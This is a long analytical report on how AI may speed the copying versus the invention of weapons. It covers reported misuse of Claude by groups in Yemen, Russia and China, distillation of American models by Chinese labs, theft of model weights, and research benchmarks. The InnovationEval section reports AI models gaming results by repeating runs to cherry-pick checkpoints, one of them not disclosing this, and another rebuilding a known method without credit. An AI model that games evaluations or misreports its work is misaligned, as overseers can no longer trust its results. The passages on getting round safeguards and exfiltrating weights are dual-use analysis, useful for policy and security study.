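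An editable model is most useful when the follower can't copy a weapon exactly. The Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 had to recalculate its structure because their mills rolled sheet metal in metric thicknesses. With an editable model, they could have changed each thickness and had a computer recalculate the weight and strength in minutes. They would still have needed to build and fly the bomber to check the results.

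Materials are harder to recover than shapes, because a chemical analysis doesn't reveal how the maker processed the metal. A turbine blade cast as a single crystal, for example, will survive heat and stress that would deform an ordinary casting of the same composition. AI can help interpret laboratory measurements and suggest which process to try next, but each trial still needs a furnace, a finished blade and a long test at high temperature. There is little public evidence on how much time AI saves here, and the software results above are no substitute for it.

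### Six cases of weapons work

The best public evidence on weapons themselves is Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes six operations that used Claude for conventional weapons work. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used Claude in place of human software engineers and ran several copies at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The company banned the accounts, but the group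 had already built simulation tools that don't depend on Claude.

| Operation | Use of Claude | Copying or new design | Furthest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen: missiles | Writing control software | New software for familiar types of weapon | One test flight, apparently a failure |
| Russia: drone swarm | Writing software for drones that work together and choose targets | New design | Simulations, and code on real circuit boards |
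| China: anti-torpedo system | Drafting a specification and a proposal of over 200 pages; writing some software | Own design, compared with American systems | Documents and partial software |
| China: suppressing air defences | Writing about 16 software modules for planning attacks on radars and missile sites | New design | Twelfth version of the software |
| China: directed-energy weapons | Collecting public information on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Preparation for copying and countermeasures | Briefings for senior officials |
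| Russia: procurement | Finding suppliers and drafting purchase documents | Neither; buying goods | Orders, including one described as shipped |

Only the Chinese group that studied directed-energy weapons set out to reverse engineer a particular foreign weapon. It worked from public sources and was asking about one microwave weapon within days of the first public news of it. AI may shorten the earliest stages of catching up, even without theft. The theft of the drone vision system, which Anthropic classes as a cyber operation, is the only case in its report where a group is known to have reverse engineered a stolen military product.

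Success by the Yemeni group would have counted as imitation, even though the group didn't copy a specific missile, because other states already field guided rockets and long-range missiles. A group or state that knows a weapon is possible can have AI write new software for it from openly available material. An analyst who looks only for stolen designs would miss this route.

These six cases can't show how common such work is, because they include only Anthropic users whom the company caught. The Chinese group working on air defences also ran its own model on an internal network, where no AI company could watch it. In the four operations that developed weapons, the groups already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. The cases therefore show AI helping people who could already do part of the job, but are weak evidence that it would help a beginner.

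People also disagree about how much the AI contributed. In *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted more cases like the Yemeni one, because AI spreads expertise to people who lacked it. A reader, Clive Robinson, objected in the comments that the guidance work was "A 2nd year undergraduate 'group' project". He pointed out that university rocket clubs already run their control systems on cheap hobby computers, and that plenty of free code exists.

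Robinson is probably right about the basic software, so Claude may have saved the group no more than the few months a student team would have needed to write it. But his objection is weaker for the group's work as a whole, because student rockets don't have to hit a target and student teams rarely work on three missile programmes at once, as this group did. The failed flight doesn't show how much Claude helped, because either the software or the hardware could have caused the failure.

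### Software compared with metal

AI speeds up software work the most because a computer can check much of the result immediately. A model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again many times in an hour. In tests by Kohli and colleagues, one round of compiler feedback raised the number of working functions by about a quarter. Once the software works, a factory can also load it onto ten thousand drones at almost no cost, whereas workers have to cast, machine and inspect new parts for every copy of a jet engine.

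The next table compares two hypothetical rebuilding jobs, a fighter engine and a small drone whose main advantage is its software. The months and speed-ups are invented, but they match the evidence in showing large gains for software and small ones for manufacture and testing.

| Work | Speed-up from AI | Drone, months without AI | Drone, months with AI | Engine, months without AI | Engine, months with AI |
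|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | 12 | 2.4 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Shapes and drawings | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Materials and manufacture | 1.2 | 6 | 5.0 | 60 | 50.0 |
| Testing | 1.25 | 3 | 2.4 | 42 | 33.6 |
| Total | | 24 | 10.8 | 120 | 88.8 |

Copying the drone takes 55 percent less time, and copying the engine takes 26 percent less. Copying the engine saves more months, 31 against 13, because the job is much longer, but the follower still needs more than seven years. Most of the engine's saving comes from the modest gains in manufacture and testing.

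Testing is slow for missiles as well. Suppose a programme needs ten test flights, and after each one engineers spend two weeks finding the fault and the workshop then spends six weeks building the next rocket. The ten rounds take 80 weeks. If AI cuts the time spent finding each fault to two days, they take about 63. Better simulation could save more by reducing the number of flights. If it also caught enough faults on the ground to make three flights unnecessary, the programme would take about 44 weeks. But a simulation's accuracy depends on the data used to build it, and a group that has never had a successful flight has little data of its own.

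### A recovered design is not a production line

A rival that has recovered a weapon's design still needs suppliers, machine tools and experienced workers to produce it. China took decades to produce the Spey engine even though it had the drawings. Analysts nonetheless often assume that a rival can produce a weapon once it has recovered the design.

Better evidence of production would be large orders for components and machine tools, or wreckage with serial numbers that rise from month to month. The buyer in the Russian procurement case used Claude for paperwork, pricing about 40 items for each tender and finding intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. AI can therefore help a follower find parts, but it can't ensure that suppliers have enough to sell.

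Suppose a follower builds its first copy of a drone in month 12, opens a factory in month 24 and makes ten drones a month. If its army needs 500 to match the leader, it will have them in month 74. If AI recovers the design six months sooner and each later step also happens six months sooner, the army will have them in month 68, only 8 percent earlier. Doubling the factory's output to 20 a month would bring the date forward by 25 months.

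## Copying the AI itself

A state that innovates faster because it has better AI keeps that advantage only while its AI stays better. If a rival gets an equal model and enough chips to run it, the rival can invent weapons at a similar speed and also copy them faster. The duration of a weapons lead therefore depends partly on how long the state stays ahead in AI.

AI is unusually easy to copy in one respect, because a trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can run a stolen model as soon as it is loaded onto suitable chips.

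### Four routes

Published research spreads methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and developers around the world built on it. But a paper doesn't supply the training data, the computing power or the many small engineering choices that make a large training run succeed.

An AI product, like a weapon, can show rivals that an unpublished method works. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper from the Washington think tank SCSP, estimates that R1 narrowed the gap between the best Chinese and American models to about 3 points on a widely used index, from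 about 26 points in September 2023. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9 points.

Open-weight models spread existing AI abilities because anyone can download, modify and privately run them. But users don't get the training data or the staff who could make the next model. Large models also need expensive hardware. Stored at one byte per parameter, a single copy of Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each.

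The best American models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights secret, so open release does little to give China those models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) contrasts the leading American laboratories, which have bet on superior computing power, with a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment. Open release helps third countries and armed groups much more, because they can download a strong Chinese model a few months after the Americans reach the same level.

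Distillation copies skills from a model's answers. The follower sends a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains its own "student" model on the replies. The follower never sees the teacher's weights, and it needs a decent model of its own to start from. According to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because it gets repeated use out of one expensive query.

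Stealing the weights gives the follower the complete model, including abilities nobody thought to ask about. It is also the only one of these methods that works on a model the developer hasn't released or offered to customers. The thief still lacks the chips to run the model on a large scale and the knowledge to train its successor.

### Military distillation in China

Most of the public evidence on military distillation comes from a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Reuters found that military researchers had trained specialised Chinese systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, analysed over 60 of the papers and said the researchers were trying to capture the reasoning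 behind the answers, which is harder to teach a model than the answers themselves.

Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified work. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The Chinese model could then run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media.

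These cases show that the practice is common, but not that it has produced better weapons. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation. The two examples closest to the battlefield were an image-processing model that a drone can run without a radio link and a naval target-recognition model. Reuters doesn't identify the teacher model as American in either case, and the naval test was a simulation. Engineers everywhere use distillation to shrink their own models, so a paper about distillation isn't by itself evidence of copying from a rival.

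### Distillation by Chinese AI companies

The commercial campaigns are much larger. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of using its models, without permission, to train their own, and gave figures for five of them. An exchange is one request and its reply. The daily averages are calculated from the totals, and those for Alibaba and Moonshot assume the activity lasted the full three months.

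| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

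Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and saving the replies. Anthropic could therefore see those requests. One customer, whom it considers probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person and thought the model was Kimi. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant, to help design training environments and study model architecture. Such help may also narrow the gap, but a count of copied answers wouldn't include it.

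In July, before Anthropic published its figures, Moonshot denied the Trump administration's allegation that it had built Kimi K3 through distillation, and credited its own innovations. The Chinese government has rejected the American accusations as AI "hegemonism" and says American companies do similar things. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official quoted by AsiaOne. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

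Both governments accept that distillation is an ordinary method, so the dispute is about permission and deception. Anthropic gives detailed evidence on that point, describing thousands of fraudulent accounts and the techniques each company used. But outsiders can't check the counts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

It is much less clear how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP notes that benchmark results don't show how much of the gain comes from distillation and how much from China's own progress. Anthropic says distillation brought significant improvements in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these companies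 collected, which makes a large effect plausible. Measuring the effect would require training the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models, which only the companies could do.

Distillation is more useful for staying close behind a leading developer than for overtaking it, because the model being copied has to be available first. Copying can start soon after a release, though. SCSP cites a report that MiniMax, another Chinese company, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had trained an Alibaba model partly on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. East German industry seems to have had a similar problem with stolen technology.

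The leader can also make distillation harder. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model after safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards. One company's protections therefore achieve little if a rival sells a similar model with weaker ones.

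Anthropic also found that distillation can improve a student model's biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. The student does not inherit the teacher model's safeguards. A weapons laboratory could therefore benefit from a model distilled for commercial purposes, even if none of the copied exchanges were about weapons.

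### Stealing the weights

In 2024 Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which became the standard reference on the subject. They listed 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. They also defined five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They judged that no company could yet reach the highest level. Anthropic tightened its protection of model weights in May 2025, but its new standard was not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

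Since then both attackers and defenders have gained much better tools, including models like GPT-6.2 Astra. AI companies publish little about how their defences perform against real attacks, so an analyst can't tell which side has gained more. It would be unwise to assume that a determined great power can't get the weights.

A company can slow the theft of a large model by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. Copying out a 2.8-terabyte model takes 32 days at one megabyte a second, but less than eight hours at 100 megabytes a second. Such a limit is practical because a model's normal output is mostly text, which takes up very little space. The limit doesn't stop an insider who can reach the storage and carry out a drive. Wider access also makes leaks more likely. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta started sharing them with approved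 researchers.

A stolen model loses its value faster than most stolen weapon designs. If the follower would have built an equal model in eight months anyway, the theft saves it at most eight months on that model. To keep up with the leader, it would have to steal each new model or use the stolen one to speed up its own AI research. Stealing an unreleased model saves more time, because the follower might otherwise have needed a year or longer to match it.

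### How far behind the followers are

The gap is usually expressed as the time since a leading model first reached the score of the follower's best model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The gap for open-weight models is therefore not the same as the gap for Chinese models.

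Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. They found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in an October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI, the research group that tracks AI progress and produces the index, had earlier found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

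Some of the disagreement comes from how the lag is measured. Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. Suppose the leader releases a model scoring 148 in January and another scoring 153 in April, and the follower reaches 150 in August. The lag is seven months if measured from the January model, four if measured from the April model, and about six if measured from the point where a straight line between them reaches 150. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 discusses these three options and prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

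Very low estimates of the gap often measure something other than the time needed to match the newest models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, and a headline put the gap at a couple of weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi beat Claude Opus 4.8 in one general ranking of text models, and that Opus had been Anthropic's flagship until June. By that standard, Kimi was about a month behind. But the result is weak evidence of how long Moonshot would need to match the newer models that had replaced Opus.

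China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent of performance. Percentages like this are hard to interpret. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored 158 and Claude Fable 5 scored 163, which is also a difference of about 3 percent. Epoch AI calculated that the leading models had been gaining 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points represent about four months of progress.

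A follower that stays four months behind the leading models can still be falling further behind in ability. The average gap in early 2026 was four months and 8 points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months of progress. Leading models had probably begun improving faster, though the jumps between releases could explain part of the difference.

### Why the tests can mislead

A developer can raise a model's test scores more than its usefulness by training on similar questions or by letting the model use far more computing on each answer. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, suspects that Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, and estimates that it is about six months behind, and at least four. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare models from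 several years using a single set.

Kimi K3's hacking results show that the gap can look very different on hard practical tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a 32-step simulated attack that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi did so in none. Still, Kimi completed the simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can already do some of the same work, though less reliably.

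Open-weight models trail closed ones by more in hacking than Raschka's three months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, matched the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, as The Decoder reported. The institute also found a larger gap when it looked beyond narrow hacking tasks, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Weapons research is more like long, varied work than an exam, so the higher estimates are probably a better guide to it.

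All these figures also leave out models that a leader keeps to itself. A government working with its country's best laboratory may have a model months before the public does, and that time has to be added to the measured gap. For public models, three to eight months is a reasonable range for the gap at the end of 2026.

### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in the chips needed to run AI on a large scale. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) is about a site in Inner Mongolia. The site's estimated computing capacity is 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and is expected to have about 141,000 by early 2028. By another Epoch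 AI estimate, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly twenty times as many as Horinger.

Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the gap between the United States and China, because a country can spread its chips over many smaller sites. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites estimates that the United States had about 70 percent of the world's AI computing and China about 15 percent, roughly a fivefold lead. It also cites a RAND estimate that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. Chinese companies can add to their supply by smuggling chips and by using foreign data centres remotely, two methods that CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists alongside distillation.

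H100-equivalents are a crude unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate them by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. Peak speed doesn't show how well the chip's memory keeps up or how often its software fails. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Huawei chips to run models rather than train them, which fits that expectation.

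The gap is unlikely to close soon. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The shortage already affects users. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions in July 2026 because it lacked computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

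A follower can therefore be close behind in the quality of its best model and far behind in how many copies it can run.

### An equal model with a tenth of the copies

Suppose a follower gets a model equal to the leader's after eight months but can run only a tenth as many copies, 1,000 against 10,000. How much this matters depends on what limits the research. The time a project takes is roughly:

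time = I + W/N + P

I is the number of months of thinking that must happen in sequence, which extra copies can't shorten. W is the work that copies can share, measured in copy-months (one copy working for one month). N is the number of copies, and P is the number of months of physical testing. The table shows three hypothetical projects. Both sides need the model before they can start.

| Limited by | I | W | P | Leader's months | Follower's months, once it has the model | Follower finishes later by |
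|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 6 | 1,000 | 0 | 6.1 | 7 | 8.9 months |
| Computing | 1 | 50,000 | 0 | 6 | 51 | 53 months |
| Physical tests | 1 | 1,000 | 36 | 37.1 | 38 | 8.9 months |

A project limited by ideas might be a search for a new way to detect submarines, where each insight depends on the one before. The equal model lets the follower work almost as fast as the leader. But the leader finishes in about six months and can start on the next idea. The follower's eight-month lag in AI is longer than the project itself, so the follower finishes nearly nine months late and is about one and a half projects behind.

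The follower does far worse when computing power limits the work, as it might in training a drone swarm in millions of simulated battles. Even with an equal model, the follower needs about 50 months for work that takes the leader six. If it bought enough chips to double its number of copies every year, it would need about 27 months.

Physical tests are more likely to limit work on a new jet engine or missile. In that case, having an equal model does bring the follower close to the leader, because a nine-month delay is only about a quarter of the 37 months the leader needs. The follower could also start testing with its older, weaker model and lose less than eight months. Test sites then matter more than chips. If the follower could run only half as many tests a month, it would finish almost four years after the leader despite having the same AI.

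The number of copies available for weapons is also partly a political choice, since most of a country's AI chips serve ordinary customers. Suppose the follower has a tenth as many chips as the leader. If the leader gave 1 percent of its chips to weapons research and the follower gave 10 percent, both would have the same number of copies working on weapons, and the follower would finish the computing-limited project only eight months late. But those chips couldn't serve customers or train the follower's next model, so it might fall further behind in AI. National chip totals don't show how much each government has given to weapons research.

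## Whether AI speeds copying more than invention

A state with better AI and more chips can still lose ground if AI speeds its rival's copying more than the state's own invention. No public study has measured both effects for a weapon. The closest evidence comes from software, where several teams have tested whether AI models can discover something new and how well they do when someone else has already found the answer.

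### What a fair comparison would measure

An AI model that copies better than it invents doesn't necessarily speed up copying more, because people also find copying easier. The firms Mansfield studied took 70 percent as long to imitate a product as to create one. A proper measurement would time four groups of similar engineers: two inventing, with and without AI, and two copying, with and without AI.

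Suppose that without AI, invention takes 100 days and copying takes 70. With AI, they take 50 and 35. The engineers still copy faster than they invent, but AI has doubled the speed of both, so a and b are both 2 and the follower stays the same number of generations behind. If copying with AI took only 20 days, b would be 3.5 and the follower would be fewer generations behind.

Most published tests instead measure how much of a known result a model can reach within a fixed budget. That shows whether AI can do the work alone, but not how much time it saves a team of people. The tests can therefore suggest whether a or b is larger, but not the value of either.

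### Rediscovering a training method

The most direct test is InnovationEval, which Epoch AI ran on several leading models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the method. The researchers picked a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one. The researchers then compared each model's improvement with SDPO's.

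On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when the researchers compared scores after similar training times and left out gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even that 15 percent seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Owen (2026), the full report of the same title, puts Fable 5 at 2 percent, which the shorter account treats as no improvement. If SDPO had raised a test score from 50 to 60, Sol's 15 percent would have raised it to 51.5 and Fable 5's 2 percent to 50.2.

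Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model), while Sol's write-up didn't mention them. The researchers had to check everything, and a laboratory using such models would have to subtract the time spent checking from the time it saved.

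The training data for two newer models probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. The researchers then gave the older Fable 5 the full text of the paper, but that model still fell short of the original result.

Astra's score fits the idea that knowing the answer helps, but Astra was also a newer model, which may explain part of its advantage. Fable 5 is a better comparison because the same model attempted the task with and without the paper. Its failure with the paper suggests that a full written description is not enough, even in a field where building means writing code. Owen and Bye similarly conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them. The test covers only one technique, though, and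 another might have been easier to find or copy.

### Reproducing a known result

Other benchmarks test copying on its own. PaperBench, for example, measures how well an AI agent can replicate a published machine-learning paper from scratch, using criteria that the paper's authors helped write. *Into the Unknown* (2026) observes that researchers can grade such tests because a person has already done the work.

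A follower copying a weapon has a similar advantage. It knows roughly what the finished weapon should do, and if it has an example, it can compare its copy with the original. An inventor has to decide what to aim for and when the result is good enough. AI models improve fastest on work that someone can check, which is a reason to expect AI to help copying more than invention. The argument applies less to qualities the follower can't observe, such as how long an engine lasts.

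Some benchmarks also vary how much information the agent is given. One from June 2025 used the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the program behind one record and had to match the next record. Sometimes it also got hints, ranging from pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) to a description in the style of a research paper. The best models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

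Those models are too old to show what AI can do now, but the design is useful. The gap between an agent's scores with and without a hint measures how much the information helps. Stolen design documents resemble the detailed hints, while a news report about a new weapon reveals far less. InnovatorBench, summarised in Paper Notes' *InnovatorBench*, has a similar design. It uses real papers from six areas of AI research, with the key innovation removed from each paper's code, and agents have to fill the gap. An agent loses part of its score if it looks at a hint. Repeating these tests with the models of late 2026 and with human teams, and recording hours instead of scores, would give much better evidence about a and b.

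Even then, the tests would probably make copying weapons look easier than it is. Researchers write papers partly so that other people can reproduce their work, whereas weapons makers try to prevent copying. A copier with only a captured missile has to work out for itself what a paper would have explained.

### Open-ended research

In InnovationEval, a model could tell whether it was succeeding by looking at its score, but much research has no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on this kind of work using two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of AI usage, additional computing credit and full internet access, though it couldn't look up the answers because they hadn't been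 published. The human authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers scored highest on originality, at 3 and 2 out of 4, and the agents had proposed approaches much like those of the human authors. They then tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented negative results as findings, though the data couldn't support them.

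The main weakness was judgement. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with more than half the AI budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

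Seeing a leader's weapon gives a follower some of the judgement that these agents lacked. When a rival fields a fibre-optic drone, the follower learns which of many plausible ideas is worth funding, and that it shouldn't give up after the first failed prototype. An inventor's AI would have to work out both without that example, or rely on people who can. The study therefore supports the view that AI speeds copying more than invention, at least for weapons based on a new idea.

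But the evidence is thin. There were only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already chosen their own way to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think the papers were bad enough for the verdict to stand. Also, an inventor wouldn't normally leave an agent alone for six days. A good researcher who stopped it after ten hours and told it to collect better data might get much more from the same model.

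The results may also date quickly. According to *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), models in 2022 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds. By spring 2026, they succeeded at the same rate on tasks that would take about 12 hours.

### Improving a known design

AI is much better at inventing when it has a score to improve. In one contest, the goal is to train an image-recognition program to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible on a single chip. Claude Fable 5 beat the best known solution, while earlier models made only marginal changes, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger trial, in which 18 models made 153 unsupervised runs, some lasting eight days, on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun. Kirgis and colleagues list it among the cases in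 which agents have beaten expert humans.

Some of these improvements are more inventive than others. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sorted the nanoGPT records by whether contestants had invented the idea during the contest, adapted it from existing work or imported it unchanged. Muon, a human-invented method for adjusting a model's weights during training, cut the training time by 21 percent, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts this kind of contribution with an AI system that made part of the protein-modelling program AlphaFold run over 15 percent faster than the best human version. The experts who had set that task called the AI's strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

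Much weapons work consists of improving a known design. A missile's next version may fly further on the same principle, and a drone's next software release may recognise more kinds of vehicle. AI could speed this work for the leader as much as it speeds copying for the follower. But the follower can also use AI to improve its copy, as Chinese planners intend when they speak of "re-innovation".

### The evidence from mathematics

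The best case that AI speeds invention comes from mathematics, where it has done much more than improve other people's methods. In August 2026 OpenAI's Astra model solved ten major open problems. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* reports a Claude model's assessment that any one of the solutions could plausibly support a case for a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859.

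These results show that AI can do more than copy. They also seem to conflict with the poor scores in InnovationEval, which tested several models from the same year. The difference probably comes from how researchers check the work. A computer can verify a formal proof step by step, and little is lost if the proof is wrong. Testing a new training method requires an expensive experiment with a noisy result, and the models in InnovationEval exploited the noise.

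An inventor can also afford a 9 percent success rate if testing ideas is cheap. Suppose an AI proposes 100 ideas and 9 of them work. Testing them all costs $1,000 if a computer can check each one for $10, but $200 million if each one needs a $2 million test flight. In the second case, the inventor would do better to have experts discard most of the ideas first.

Most weapons research is more like the test flights than the proofs. Codebreaking, signal processing and some kinds of planning are closer to mathematics, so AI could greatly speed invention in these fields for both sides. A follower that can invent its own algorithms has less need to copy them.

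### Claims of faster weapons development

Public claims that AI shortens development vary widely in quality, and some change as people repeat them. The table traces five of them to their origins.

| Claim | Origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI will fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 | Microsoft's chief executive | A company's goal |
| AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030 | Pruet and colleagues | An imagined scenario |
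| Weapons development in Ukraine takes months instead of years | *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* | A real change, but the war could explain it without AI |
| A group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers for missiles | Anthropic | Observed use, but no estimate of the time saved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks of work | OpenAI | The developer's own account, about AI and not weapons |

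None of these sources compares how long the same weapon took to develop with and without AI. The Yemeni case is the best evidence that AI has entered weapons development, because Anthropic could see the work.

OpenAI says Sol carried out the post-training of Luna, a smaller model. Post-training is the late stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page technical description of the models doesn't mention Sol's contribution. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* also reports OpenAI's claim that each of its researchers generated more than twice as much AI text with GPT-5.6 as before. That measures how much the researchers use AI, which could double without doubling their discoveries. According to the same article, Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes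 of approach, and that people now make fewer than 10% of decisions about direction. If so, AI speeds the routine part of invention most, which fits the contest results.

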